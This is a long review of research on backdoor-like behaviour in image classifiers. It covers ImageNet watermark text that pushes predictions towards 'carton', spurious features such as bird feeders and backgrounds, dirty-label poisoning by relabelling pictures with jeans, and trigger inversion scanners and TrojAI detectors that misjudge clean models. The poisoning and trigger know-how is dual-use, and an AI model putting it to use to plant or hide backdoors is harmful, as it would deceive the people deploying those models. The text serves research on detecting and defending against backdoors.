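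This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the ResNet-50. Li and colleagues show examples from LAION without counting them, and OpenAI has not published its own dataset. The effect is also small. With the writing, OpenAI's CLIP recognised six more of the 50 cartons, and its average carton probability for those pictures rose by 1.75 points. Real packaging often has text on it, so an association between writing and boxes could also be legitimate.

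Training on more pictures did not reliably help. SEER lost less than half as much accuracy as the RegNet trained only on ImageNet. But a smaller transformer, ViT-B/16, lost 7.7 points after SWAG training on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures and linear probing, compared with 6.7 points after ordinary ImageNet training.

All of these models date from 2022 or earlier, so their scores say little about the vision-language models of late 2026. *SwordBench* (2026) includes a different test that is also called ImageNet-W, which covers CLIP, the related model SigLIP, and DINOv2, a model trained only on pictures. This test gives each of ten classes its own text watermark and adds it to the class's pictures during training, so the results concern correlations that the researchers created. *SwordBench* suggests that CLIP and SigLIP learn to attend to hints in text and that DINOv2 does not. If so, models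 trained on captions may have a further weakness, because they can respond to what a watermark says as well as to what it looks like.

### Monitors, brooms, aprons and safes

Li and colleagues looked for a shift towards one class, while Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, asked which of the 1,000 classes respond to watermarks at all. They started with a collection of 1,000 sample pictures, one per class, and removed two that already had Chinese watermarks. They then made four sets of copies of the remaining 998, adding seven random characters at a random position in each copy. One set used Chinese characters, one Latin letters, one Hindi characters and one digits.

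They ran the pictures through 20 networks trained on ImageNet and recorded the score for every class. For each class, they calculated an AUROC, which measures how well the class's score separates watermarked pictures from clean ones. Values near 1 mean watermarked pictures score higher, and values near 0 mean they score lower. They ranked the classes by their average AUROC over the 20 networks.

Chinese characters produced much higher values than the other three sets. The classes that responded most to Latin letters, Hindi characters or digits included "web site" and "book jacket", which have an obvious connection with text. Those that responded to Chinese characters included "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", which do not. Suppliers photograph all four products for sale, so the explanation for the cartons may apply to them too, but Bykov and colleagues did not count the watermarks in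 each class.

Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) found some supporting evidence in an earlier study, *DORA*. A ResNet-18 gave high "broom" and "safe" scores to some of the same pictures, although the two objects look nothing alike. Those pictures all contained a watermark.

The AUROC can be high even when the watermark doesn't change the network's prediction. Suppose the "broom" score is between 1 and 2 for clean pictures and between 3 and 4 for watermarked ones, while the score for the correct class is always around 12. The AUROC is then a perfect 1, but the network never predicts "broom".

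The same caution applies to the study's most striking number, the 285 classes that were sensitive to Chinese characters in GoogLeNet, an older network. Bykov and colleagues measured sensitivity as

d = max(A, 1 − A)

where *A* is the AUROC. This counts a class whose score consistently falls in the same way as one whose score rises. So the study shows that the writing affects many more classes than "carton", but it doesn't show that GoogLeNet has 285 natural triggers. To find those, someone would have to count how often each class becomes the network's answer.

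### What fine-tuned networks inherit

Developers often reuse a network trained on ImageNet for a task with less data. They keep the layers that turn a picture into a list of features and train a new last layer, sometimes adjusting the rest. If one of those features responds to Chinese writing, the new model starts with that feature too.

*DORA* describes such features. One of the 512 features that a ResNet-18 passes to its last layer separated pictures with random Chinese characters from the same pictures without them, with an AUROC of 0.94. A DenseNet-121 had one feature that responded to Chinese characters and another to Latin letters. Both remained after Bykov and colleagues fine-tuned the whole DenseNet on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. The Latin feature's AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

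A short calculation shows why a new task may leave such a feature alone. The last layer computes the score of class *c* as

s_c = Σᵢ w_cᵢ · aᵢ

where *aᵢ* is the value of feature *i* and *w_cᵢ* is its weight for that class. With the usual loss, the slope with respect to the weight is

(p_c − y_c) · aᵢ

where *p_c* is the probability that the model gives to class *c*, and *y_c* is 1 if that is the correct class and 0 otherwise. If the new training pictures contain no writing and the writing feature is always 0, the slope is 0 as well. Training then has no reason to change the weight, which stays near its random starting value unless a separate penalty shrinks it. When a picture with writing arrives later, the feature might jump to 5 and change every class's score by five times its weight. The class that gains most depends on the random starting values.

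The new model thus inherits a detector for writing but not its link to "carton", a class the new model may not even have. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov and colleagues found this sensitivity to writing after training a new last layer for Caltech-256, a dataset of 256 kinds of object, on top of a fixed DenseNet-161. The sensitivity fell considerably when they left out the 0.5% of features that responded most to Chinese writing, so those features were probably the cause.

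Neither study shows how often the writing changes the new model's answers. The X-ray experiment shows that a text detector survived, but not that text changes a diagnosis. Still, if the hospital's X-rays have letters on them, a network that already detects text can probably learn the hospital shortcut described in the first section more easily.

### How the writing compares with an injected trigger

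The white squares that Wang and colleagues injected into their models, described in the first section, are a useful comparison, but the tasks were not the same, so only the large differences mean much.

| | Carton writing | Injected white square |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on pictures of other classes | Average carton probability of about 7.6% for ResNet-50 and under 1% for ViT-L/16 | Attack success rate of 97.0% to 99.9% |
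| Source classes | Some pictures from unrelated classes, such as goldfish and hens | Nearly all pictures outside the target class |
| Size | A strip of about 15% of the picture, mostly gaps between strokes | About 1% of the picture |
| Transparency | Half transparent | Opaque |
| Position | Across the middle in ImageNet-W | Fixed by the attacker |
| Other models | Some effect on every model that Li and colleagues tested | Models trained on the poisoned data |

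The watermark text is a far weaker trigger for an attacker because it needs more space and usually fails to make the model answer "carton". *Mark My Words* found that characters in random positions also change class scores, but it did not measure how often they change the model's answer.

The watermark probably misleads models more often when the object already resembles a carton. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* tested VGG16 on cartons and the four classes it most often confuses with them: crates, envelopes, packets and safes. The researchers added half-transparent watermarks, copied from three training pictures, to a quarter of the pictures that did not show cartons. Accuracy on the five classes fell from about 82% to 76%. With 50 pictures per class, that is about 15 more errors among the 50 altered pictures, so even for these similar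 classes, most of the altered pictures did not go from being classified correctly to incorrectly.

Anders and colleagues explain the weakness of artifacts much as Turner and colleagues explain the weakness of clean-label poisoning. In both cases, the marked training images also show the labeled object. The network can therefore use the Chinese writing as extra evidence for a carton without having to learn to predict "carton" when the image shows a goldfish.

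But an accidental mark can be a strong trigger. Anders and colleagues trained ten small networks to recognise handwritten digits. For each network, they chose a different digit, coloured 20% of its training pictures and left the rest white. When they then coloured every test picture, the accuracy of five networks fell from at least 98% to below 30%, and these networks mostly answered with the digit that had been coloured in training. Two other networks had hardly learned the colour. The share of coloured pictures was the same each time, so it doesn't alone determine how strong a trigger becomes.

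The carton writing has one advantage over most injected triggers, which work only on models affected by the tampering. It had some effect on models from several organisations because they had all learned from ImageNet or similar web pictures. Anyone could add it to a photograph without access to the models.

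## Which other objects, backgrounds and markings act as triggers?

Unlike the carton writing, many features that go with an ImageNet class are part of the scene, such as a bird feeder or a stretch of water, so they are hard to copy onto another photograph. Some researchers add the feature to pictures of other classes, as an attacker would. Others look for pictures that contain the feature but not the class's object, or check whether a model does worse on that class when the feature is missing. Only adding the feature shows directly whether it can override another object.

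### Tennis balls and antlers

Khaddaj and colleagues use the tennis ball from the first section to argue that an attacker may not need to change the training data. They say most definitions of a backdoor would cover such a small change to a picture. But they use the ball only as an illustration and give no attack success rate for it. ImageNet also gives each picture a single label, so a model shown a dog with a tennis ball has to choose between two reasonable answers.

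Their other example is deer antlers in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. They say that adding antlers to pictures of other classes makes models more likely to classify them as "deer", and credit this to *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a backdoor scanner. One experiment in *ABS* used a network poisoned to classify pictures with a yellow rectangle as "airplane". Trigger inversion for "deer", which the attack had not targeted, returned a pattern that probably represented an antler. For "airplane", it returned something close to the yellow rectangle 60% of the time and a pattern that probably represented a wing the other 40%, depending on the random starting point.

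This experiment is weaker evidence than a test with real antlers because the network had been tampered with, though for a different class, and the researchers identified the antler by eye in a blurry optimised pattern. It still shows that ordinary parts of an object can compete with an injected trigger in the same search.

Both triggers are true features of their class, so neither is a dataset artifact.

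### Bird feeders, graffiti and eucalyptus

Hummingbirds and bird feeders often appear in the same photograph. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues searched all of ImageNet for features like the feeder, which often appear with an object but are not part of it. They call such a feature harmful if it is enough to make a model predict the class when the object is absent.

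Their method, *neural PCA*, splits up the class score s_c from the previous section, which is the sum of the features aᵢ, each multiplied by its weight w_cᵢ.

The network they used, a ResNet-50, has 2,048 features, so each picture has a list of 2,048 contributions w_cᵢ · aᵢ(x). Call this list ψ(x), and its average over the class's training pictures ψ̄. Principal component analysis, or PCA, finds the directions v₁, v₂, … in which the lists for one class vary most, with every direction at right angles to the others. The score then becomes

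s_c(x) = average score + α₁(x) + α₂(x) + …

α_l(x) = (sum of the entries of v_l) × (v_l · (ψ(x) − ψ̄))

Each α is the number of points that one component adds to the class score, compared with an average training picture of that class.

This helps because a bird feeder is fully visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training pictures and partly visible in another 15%. These pictures differ from the other hummingbird pictures in a consistent way, so they can have their own component. An earlier method examined the individual features with the largest average contributions. For hummingbirds, those features all picked out similar pictures, and the method missed the feeder.

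Neuhaus and colleagues then turned each component into something a person could judge:

1. They took the 128 components with the most variation in each class. For each component, they started with a plain grey picture and changed its pixels, within a limit, to make α as large as possible.
2. They kept the ten components whose pictures the network most confidently assigned to the class.
3. A person looked at each picture, the five training pictures with the highest α, and heatmaps for all six. The person marked the component as spurious if the optimised picture mainly showed something other than the class object, the training pictures consistently showed the same thing, and the heatmaps were mostly bright outside the class object.

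The first step needs an *adversarially trained* network, which has learned to resist small changes designed to mislead it, because the optimised picture would look like noise with an ordinary network. Checking one class took about 45 seconds, and all 1,000 took about 13 hours. The first person marked 337 components, and 322 of them, in 230 classes, remained after a second person checked them.

To test the findings on real photographs, the researchers sorted the 9 million pictures in Open Images, another public collection, by α. They examined the top 625 for each of several features and kept those that four networks all assigned to the class even though the class object was absent. This left a range of 77 pictures (for "hummingbird") to 179 (for "freight car"). Open Images has few pictures of hummingbird feeders, and many of its pictures for that class showed red flowers, so the researchers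 added feeder pictures from Flickr.

| Feature without the object | Predicted class | Probability in the ten published examples |
|---|---|---:|
| Bird feeder | Hummingbird | 78–94% |
| Graffiti | Freight car | 79–97% |
| Eucalyptus and other plants | Koala | 36–74% |
| Water jet | Fireboat | 53–84% |

The researchers selected these pictures because the networks got them wrong, so the examples show that the mistake happens but not how often a feeder leads to the answer "hummingbird". For many of the pictures, the networks also had no correct option. Standard ImageNet has no class for bird feeders, and a network has to choose one of its 1,000 classes even when none fits.

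A few pictures avoid this second problem. Some show bees on a feeder, and one shows a grasshopper among leaves. ImageNet has classes for both insects, but the networks classified the bees as "hummingbird" and the grasshopper as "koala". Here the surroundings overrode an object that the networks had a class for, much as a trigger would.

The water jet works slightly differently because fireboats and fountains both have one. It is more common in the fireboat training pictures, so networks misclassify many fountains as fireboats. That error can lower the ordinary test score, while misclassifying a feeder without a bird would not, because the test set has no class for it.

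### Do newer models make the same mistakes?

For a broader comparison, Neuhaus and colleagues built Spurious ImageNet, which has 75 pictures for each of 100 features. Each picture shows the feature without the class object, and at least two of the four networks had assigned the picture to that class. For each class, they used AUROC to measure how well a model's class probability separates real pictures of the class from these misleading ones.

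The adversarially trained ResNet-50 averaged 0.630, meaning it scored a misleading picture above a real one about 37% of the time. That network was used to help select the pictures, which puts it at a disadvantage. Other models trained only on standard ImageNet also made many mistakes. A large ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, scored 0.803, and a ViT-B transformer scored 0.850.

The same type of transformer scored 0.917 after first training on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of the dataset. This version has separate classes for bird feeders, eucalyptus and flags, so a network can learn to distinguish them. American flags still strongly affected the flagpole class, and shopfronts strongly affected the bookshop class. Two models pretrained with CLIP on LAION-2B and then fine-tuned on ImageNet's labels scored 0.879 and 0.912. More data seems to weaken these associations without removing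 them, at least for models of that period.

### How many classes are affected?

*Spuriosity Rankings* reports a larger count. The study examined the five features that contributed most to each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, again in an adversarially trained network, and asked people whether each feature was part of the object. Of these 5,000 class-feature pairs, 630 were spurious, affecting 357 classes. Whether a feature is spurious depends on the class. For example, a feature that responds to flowers is legitimate evidence for a daisy but spurious for a monarch butterfly.

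The count is about twice as high as the 322 features in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, mainly because its criteria were looser. People judged most features by where their heatmaps were bright, and a feature did not have to trigger the class by itself. Both studies looked at only five or ten candidates per class, so they could have missed rarer marks, and neither number is a count of natural triggers.

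The study then used the features to sort each class's pictures. It defines the *spuriosity* of a picture *x* for class *c* as

spuriosity(x) = average over the spurious features i of (rᵢ(x) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

where rᵢ(x) is the strength of feature *i* in the picture, and μᵢ and σᵢ are its mean and standard deviation over the class. Otters in water get a high value and otters on land a low one. Subtracting a model's accuracy on the lowest-ranked pictures from its accuracy on the highest-ranked ones gives the *spurious gap*.

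All 89 models in the study did worse on the low-ranked pictures, with accuracy 10% to 30% lower. The gap varied much more between classes than between models, and different models tended to have large gaps in the same classes. This suggests that the training data matters more than the type of network or the training method. The carton writing, which affected models from several organisations, fits this pattern.

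In a few classes, models did better when the feature was missing. This can happen when the feature is more strongly associated with another class, which the model then predicts instead, as could occur with fireboats and fountains. Many of the highly ranked pictures in these classes also had wrong labels or contained several objects, so not all of the errors were due to the models.

The two studies seem to disagree about adversarially trained networks, which had the smallest gaps in *Spuriosity Rankings* but the worst scores on Spurious ImageNet. This may be partly because the tests measure different things, since a model can recognise otters on land and still mistake empty water for an otter. How Neuhaus and colleagues selected their pictures probably explains some of the rest.

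A spurious gap is also weak evidence for a trigger. If a model misses otters on land, water helps it recognise otters, but adding water to a picture of a dog may not make the model label it "otter".

### Can a background override the object?

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of backgrounds by moving objects onto new ones in *Noise or Signal*. They grouped ImageNet classes into nine broad classes: dogs, birds, vehicles, reptiles, carnivores, insects, instruments, primates and fish. Each had 5,045 training and 450 test pictures with a box around the object.

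They removed objects by covering the box around each one with copies of the surrounding background. To move an object, they cut it out along its outline and pasted it onto one of these empty backgrounds. The table shows the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on the standard ImageNet classes and the other trained on the nine broad classes with a larger set of ImageNet pictures. Random guessing would give 11%.

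| Test pictures | Trained on standard ImageNet (%) | Trained on nine classes (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| Object on a background from the same class | 82.3 | 89.9 |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3 | 75.6 |
| Background without the object | 17.8 | 43.6 |

Cutting and pasting alone lowers accuracy (second row), so the effect of the wrong background is the difference between the second and third rows, which is 6.0 points for the first network and 14.3 for the second. Across all the networks in the study, this difference was 6 to 14 points for those trained on standard ImageNet and 13 to 22 for those trained on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues checked whether the number of classes or the amount of data explained why the standard ImageNet group relied less on backgrounds, but found no evidence for either.

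More accurate networks made better use of the background and were less easily misled by it. Among the five networks trained on nine classes, the least accurate classified 41.5% of images correctly from the background alone, and lost 22.0 percentage points of accuracy when the background did not match the object. The most accurate classified 45.7% correctly and lost 13.0 points. Context can be useful, and the better networks probably combined it with stronger evidence from the object.

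Random backgrounds show the average effect, but an attacker could choose the background, so the researchers looked for the most misleading ones. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network predict the background's class. This figure is not an attack success rate as the first section defines it, because both the background and the target class could differ from object to object.

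Their results for insects are closer to that definition. They put objects from the other eight classes on backgrounds from insect pictures. With the most effective background, the ResNet-50 trained on nine classes classified 52% of these objects as insects. When the researchers could pick a different insect background for each object, the figure rose to about 67%. A few insect backgrounds were far more effective than the rest. Other classes gave similar results.

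Some of the 52% may come from the cutting and pasting, which could cause the network to classify an object as an insect on any background. Subtracting the share of the same objects that the network classifies as insects on neutral backgrounds would correct for this. Even so, the result is the strongest measured example here of an ordinary background acting as a trigger.

Xiao and colleagues also linked the effect to the training data. They trained a network on objects with random backgrounds, so the background carried no information about the class. When shown backgrounds alone, this network chose the correct class only about 15% of the time. It was 17.3 percentage points more accurate than a network trained on the original pictures when both were tested on pictures with random backgrounds, but it was less accurate on unedited pictures.

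The study also says that about 35% of the test pictures require their background for a correct answer, but "require" is probably too strong. The figure counts pictures that the network classified correctly in their original form but incorrectly after the object was pasted onto a random background. Even if the object alone would have been enough, the new background may have misled the network, or the pasting may have damaged the object.

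### Ink on skin and tokens on X-rays

In medical images, a mark can reveal what a doctor already suspected. Surgeons draw on the skin around a lesion before removing it, so a dataset may contain more ink next to melanomas than next to benign moles. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes earlier research on a network that distinguished melanomas from benign moles. The network rated several benign moles as more dangerous when the nearby skin was marked, and its specificity, the share of benign moles it correctly called benign, fell significantly.

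The researchers who describe this result kept pictures with surgical markings in their own dataset. Their network had to distinguish melanomas that had grown deeper into the skin from those that had not. Every lesion in the dataset needed surgery, so they thought the ink was less of a problem. They acknowledge that doctors might still outline thick, suspicious-looking melanomas differently, which would again link the ink to one label.

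Ink is easy to add to a picture, and it shifts the network's answer towards "melanoma". But a network that only separates melanomas from moles has just one other class for the ink to override. The result therefore can't show whether ink would override many kinds of object, as an ordinary backdoor does.

The evidence that the hospital shortcut from the first section acts as a trigger is weaker. To show that the metal token on chest X-rays is a trigger, researchers would have to add it to scans from healthy patients and count how many diagnoses change. The same test would work for tubes and other equipment that appear more often in scans of sick patients.

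### Patterns computed from the dataset

The examples so far depend on a person recognising the feature. In *Statistical Adversaries*, Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski (2026) looked for patterns in ImageNet that are strongly linked to particular labels, whether or not a person can recognise them. They derived these patterns from the statistics of each class's images, without optimising them against any model.

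The simplest pattern of this kind would be the average picture of a class minus the average picture of the whole dataset. For goldfish, the difference might be an orange area in the middle. Adding a faint copy of it to another picture gives

x′ = x + ε · d

where *d* is the difference and ε controls its strength. The new picture is a little closer to the average goldfish, and a network that uses this colour pattern may raise its "goldfish" score. The orange comes from the fish, so a pattern like this can mix real features of the object with artifacts such as common backgrounds.

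Among many candidate patterns, some will correlate with a label by chance. Mandal and colleagues used statistical controls to remove these. They report that the remaining patterns changed predictions predictably, affected particular classes more specifically than ordinary image damage did, and worked on different types of network. An attacker could therefore prepare such a pattern from a public dataset without access to the model, whereas the universal adversarial perturbations described in the first section normally require optimisation against the target model or a substitute.

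However, a pattern can change a model's predictions without changing its top answer. According to a summary on the document-sharing site DocShare, the patterns of Mandal and colleagues moved the target class into the top few answers but did not consistently put it first. If "goldfish" rises from 300th place to fourth, for example, the model still gives its original answer, so the attack success rate does not increase. There is good evidence that the patterns have a targeted influence across many networks, but weaker evidence that they are as powerful as an injected trigger.

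### Objects that become triggers after relabelling

Some research also uses the term "natural backdoor" for cases where someone does tamper with the data. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022), also published as *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets*, looked for everyday objects that could become triggers. Studying such physical triggers normally requires taking many new photographs of the object next to other things, but the researchers expected existing datasets to contain suitable pictures already.

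One study searched ImageNet and Open Images for objects that often appear alongside others. Its method represents objects as points in a network, links those that appear together, and looks for objects with a central position. The results for Open Images included jeans, glasses, chairs and wheels.

Suppose a dataset has pictures of dogs, bicycles and sofas, and some pictures of each also show a person in jeans. An attacker could relabel only the pictures with jeans as "lighthouse". A network trained on this data can then learn to classify images with jeans as "lighthouse". This is dirty-label poisoning, even though the attacker doesn't edit any pixels.

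The jeans are natural in that they were already in the photographs, but the trigger is still injected because the connection between jeans and lighthouses exists only after the relabelling. Ordinary objects can therefore serve as triggers if an attacker supplies the correlation, but these results don't show that a network trained on the original labels would respond to jeans in this way.

### What makes an artifact work like a trigger?

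An artifact behaves like an ordinary backdoor trigger if adding it to pictures from many source classes changes the model's answer, usually to the same target class.

A feature can fail the second condition without the attack success rate alone showing it. Suppose there are ten classes of equal size, and a feature moves 90% of the pictures from one class to the target but none from the other eight. Its attack success rate is 10%, the same as for a feature that moves 10% of the pictures from each of the nine, although the first feature relies mainly on the similarity between two classes. Reporting the rate separately for each source class would distinguish them.

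| Feature | Added to pictures of other classes? | Evidence across source classes | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis ball | Yes | An example, without a success rate | Tennis ball |
| Bird feeder | No, found in real photographs | Bees on feeders, without a success rate | Hummingbird |
| Most effective insect background | Yes, in place of the original background | 52% of objects from eight other classes combined | Insect |
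| Surgical ink | Next to benign moles | Only one source class | Melanoma |
| Patterns computed from ImageNet | Yes | Target rises in rank but is not consistently first | Depends on the pattern |

The insect background comes closest to meeting all three conditions, but it replaces everything in the picture except the object. A scanner that looks for unusually small triggers would be unlikely to report it.

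## How often do clean models look poisoned to a scanner?

People found the bird feeder and insect background shortcuts in the previous section by examining the training pictures or because they knew which feature to test. A scanner instead starts with the finished model and searches for anything that works as a trigger. Tao and colleagues counted the triggers that such searches find in ordinary downloaded models. The TrojAI programme measured how often competing detectors misjudged models that the organisers knew to be clean, which is closer to a scanner's everyday error rate.

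### Searching clean models with known attacks

Tao and colleagues collected 20 types of published attack, 11 for images and nine for text, and looked for triggers of the same form in 56 models that nobody had poisoned. Twenty of the models were trained on ImageNet and 20 on CIFAR-10. Another 14 were text classifiers, and two analysed computer code.

The trigger inversion described in the first section searches for one fixed pattern in one fixed place. Tao and colleagues replaced the pattern with a general function *g*, which can also move a patch around, warp the picture or change its colours. They looked for

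the g that minimises loss(f(g(x)), t) + λ · k · (D / β)^b

where *D* is the amount by which *g* changes the picture, β is the largest change they want to allow, and *k* and *b* are constants. If *b* is 10, for example, the factor (D / β)^b is about 0.001 at half the limit, 1 at the limit and 58 at one and a half times the limit. The search can therefore use small changes almost freely but has a strong reason not to exceed β.

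They sorted the image attacks into four classes by what *D* measures. The table gives the average attack success rate on the 20 CIFAR-10 models, using each model's best result among the target classes they tried.

| Class | What *D* measures | Trigger and average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| I | Number of changed pixels | Fixed patch, 88%; patch that varies with the picture, 84%; pattern whose shape also varies, 58%; half of another picture, nearly 100% |
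| II | Total change over all pixels | Faint hidden code, 96%; slight warping, 32% |
| III | Largest change to any pixel | Blended-in image, 86%; reflection, 80%; stripes, 69% |
| IV | Change in the features that another network computes | Photo filter, 68%; sunrise style, 90% |

These rates are somewhat inflated because they include pictures that already belong to the target class, which the definition in the first section excludes. The near-perfect result for half of another picture is also unsurprising, as Tao and colleagues acknowledge, because many people would change their answer too if an aeroplane covered half of a photograph.

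They found 315 natural backdoors in total, with at least one in every model. Three existing scanners found 24, 53 and 65, all of them patches. Neural Cleanse, whose calculation the first section explains, found the fewest.

None of these counts is a false positive rate. A model can contain several triggers, and the total depends on how many target classes and trigger types the researchers try. Neural Cleanse also flags a class only if its trigger is much smaller than those of the other classes. If all ten classes in the lighthouse example had masks between 18 and 24, instead of one mask of 20 and nine of 80 or more, none would stand out. The scanner would probably classify the model as clean even though every class had a small trigger.

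The result also depends on the search method. *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020) built alternative triggers that reached 100% success on all eight poisoned TrojAI models it tested. Its triggers did not work on clean ImageNet models, and two clean TrojAI models classified more than half of the altered pictures correctly. When Tao and colleagues later tried this method on a clean ImageNet model, its triggers succeeded only about 2% of the time. They attributed this to a weakness in the method because their own search had found effective triggers in such models.

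### Do the triggers come from the dataset?

If a trigger exploits something in the training pictures, it should work on other models trained on the same pictures. Tao and colleagues tested this with eight CIFAR-10 models of different designs. They optimised each trigger on three models together, using 100 pictures, and tried it on the other five. They made four triggers, two from Class I and two from Class IV. One of each pair was meant to move every picture to the target class, and the other only pictures from one source class.

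Most of the triggers succeeded more than 70% of the time on the unseen models. The weakest, a Class IV trigger for all pictures, still changed the predictions for around half of the test set on three of those models. Changing the training settings of one network, such as the number of pictures it processed at a time, weakened some triggers but did not eliminate them. Tao and colleagues conclude that the dataset is the main cause and that the network's design and training matter less.

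The experiment supports a shared cause, but it can't show whether that cause is the dataset, because all eight models were trained on the same one. A stronger test would compare them with models trained on separately collected pictures of the same ten classes. If the triggers worked equally well on those models, they would probably depend on something about the classes or how such networks process pictures, rather than on a peculiarity of CIFAR-10.

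The revised version of the study, *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), adds an experiment with three models, each trained on a random 80% of the data. The triggers for all three consisted mostly of blue pixels, and each worked on the other two models between 81% and 96% of the time. The revision comes from the same team and reports the same 315 backdoors, now over 54 models after dropping the two for computer code, so it is not an independent replication.

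Two random selections of this size share about 80% of their pictures, so this still isn't a test on different data. The blue could reflect a colour common in the target class, like the sky-blue bands that raised the "aeroplane" output in the horse study, but Tao and colleagues didn't trace it to particular training pictures.

Triggers found on a ResNet-50 rarely worked on a vision transformer and looked like random pixels. One trigger found on the transformer showed features of the target class, and its success rate fell only from 80% to 72% on the ResNet-50. So the network's design affects what a scanner finds, and a trigger that transfers well may be a real feature of the class rather than an artifact.

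Most of the 11 image attacks produced optimised patterns or overall changes in style. The transformer's trigger and the half-pictures contain parts of the target class that a person can recognise. The blue pixels come closest to being a dataset artifact, but this is only suspected. None of the reported examples has been traced to a specific mark in the training pictures, as the carton writing was.

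The same gap appears outside image research. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026), which applies trigger inversion to code models, distinguishes natural backdoors from universal adversarial perturbations on the grounds that natural backdoors come from spurious correlations in the training data. Trigger inversion alone cannot confirm that a trigger came from such a correlation.

### How often did TrojAI's detectors misjudge clean models?

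The public page for *TrojAI*, a programme run by the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, describes the problem as checking a finished model before someone uses it. The evaluation team produced 19,264 models, about half with injected backdoors. Research teams submitted detectors, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran them on models the teams had not seen. Each detector returned a probability that a model was poisoned.

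Reese and colleagues report that false positives were a major issue throughout the programme. Detectors often reacted to ordinary classification errors, so the evaluation team tried to make the models very accurate and resistant to adversarial examples. The research teams still had to add filters to remove false alarms.

For the first 12 rounds, Reese and colleagues looked for clean models that fooled several detectors at once. They took each team's best submission and left out teams whose best was too inaccurate. A team misjudged a model if its detector gave the wrong answer at a threshold of 50%. Reese and colleagues called a clean model a natural vulnerability candidate if at least half the teams misjudged it. They had not yet checked whether these candidates had triggers.

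| Round | Task | Clean test models | Candidates | Share |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Images** | | | | |
| 1 | Classification | 50 | 7 | 14% |
| 2 | Classification | 72 | 2 | 3% |
| 3 | Classification | 144 | 11 | 8% |
| 4 | Classification | 144 | 6 | 4% |
| 10 | Object detection | 72 | 8 | 11% |
| 11 | Classification | 108 | 1 | 1% |
| **Text** | | | | |
| 5 | Sentiment | 252 | 36 | 14% |
| 6 | Sentiment | 240 | 16 | 7% |
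| 7 | Named entities | 192 | 8 | 4% |
| 8 | Question answering | 180 | 7 | 4% |
| 9 | Several tasks | 216 | 22 | 10% |
| **Other** | | | | |
| 12 | PDF files | 60 | 2 | 3% |

The share was between 4% and 14% in nine of the 12 rounds. The total for the image classification rounds was 27 of 518 clean models, or about 5%, compared with 89 of 1,080, or 8%, for text.

Some of these models could be candidates by chance. Suppose each team's detector wrongly flags 10% of clean models as poisoned, and the errors are independent. With four teams, at least two would wrongly flag the same model about 5% of the time. With two teams, one error is enough to make a model a candidate, and the share rises to 19%. With five teams, three must be wrong, and it falls to about 1%. A share of 5% is therefore not enough to show that these models have something unusual in common, and rounds with different numbers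 of teams are hard to compare.

Some TrojAI detectors used trigger inversion, but others looked for statistical irregularities in a model's parameters without running it on any images. A clean model flagged as poisoned therefore may not contain a small trigger.

### What the misjudged models had in common

Reese and colleagues then compared the candidates with the other clean models in every round except the three with only one or two candidates. For each recorded property, such as the network's design or its training data, they drew 10,000 random groups of clean models, each the same size as the candidate group. They treated a property as significant if the candidates differed more from these random groups than 95% of the groups differed from each other.

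In round 4, an image round, only the strength of adversarial training passed this test, and candidates more often had the strongest setting. Round 5, on text, showed a similar association. Half of its 36 candidates were also trained on one of the round's 11 datasets, Amazon reviews of groceries and gourmet food. Rounds 6 and 9, also on text, had similar concentrations.

Reese and colleagues offer two explanations for the dataset pattern. Training on the reviews may produce models with natural vulnerabilities, or the reviews may differ so much from the other data that the detectors work poorly on models trained on them. Only the first explanation would make the pattern an example of the problem that watermarks cause, and nobody has examined the reviews to determine which is correct.

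The associations are also less reliable than the test suggests. If a round has 20 unrelated properties, about one should pass a 95% threshold by chance. The patterns did not appear in every round, and many models with the same settings were classified correctly.

The link with adversarial training is more believable because it recurred, but its cause is unclear. In TrojAI, the clean models misjudged as poisoned tended to have had more adversarial training. Trigger size alone doesn't explain this. Tao and colleagues found patch triggers with more than 70% success in ImageNet models with weak adversarial training, but at the strongest setting the patch had to be larger than their limit. If only trigger size mattered, strong adversarial training should make clean models less likely to look poisoned. Perhaps it also changes models in other ways that confuse detectors, since Reese and colleagues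 expected it to make poisoned models harder to detect too.

### Can a patch imitate an injected trigger?

Reese and colleagues tested whether clean models contain triggers like the injected ones by attacking the models from round 11, which classify traffic signs. The injected triggers in this round included small polygons on the signs. The researchers rebuilt the process that generated the pictures so that they could optimise a patch and still get realistic results.

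They placed patches either on the sign or in the top right corner of the background, using three sizes for each location. The background patches were 48, 32 or 16 pixels wide in 256 by 256 pixel images. The smallest patches on the sign covered 5% to 15% of it, like the injected polygons. They optimised each kind of patch five times per model, from different random starting values.

Large patches worked well on both clean and poisoned models, partly because a large patch can become the main feature the model responds to. The smallest background patches usually succeeded less than 20% of the time, though a few did much better. Overall, clean models were about as vulnerable as poisoned ones, or slightly more so.

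Clean and poisoned models differed in the most successful small patches on the signs. Only poisoned models had a group with success rates above 80%, and many of these patches turned out to be versions of the attacker's trigger. Of those that started from a class the attacker had also targeted, 73% moved pictures to the attacker's chosen class. After the researchers removed patches whose source or target class overlapped with an injected trigger's, no small patch on a sign exceeded 80%, whereas the injected triggers almost always worked.

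The patch's content also mattered. Small patches that showed random noise or an unfamiliar sign almost always had success rates below 10%, so the optimised patches did more than cover part of the sign underneath.

Reese and colleagues conclude that natural vulnerabilities did not seem to distort the programme's results. For this kind of trigger, the evidence points to a gap between clean and poisoned models. But they had set out to learn whether vulnerable clean models cause more false positives, and round 11 was poorly suited to answering that because it had only one clean model that at least half the teams misjudged.

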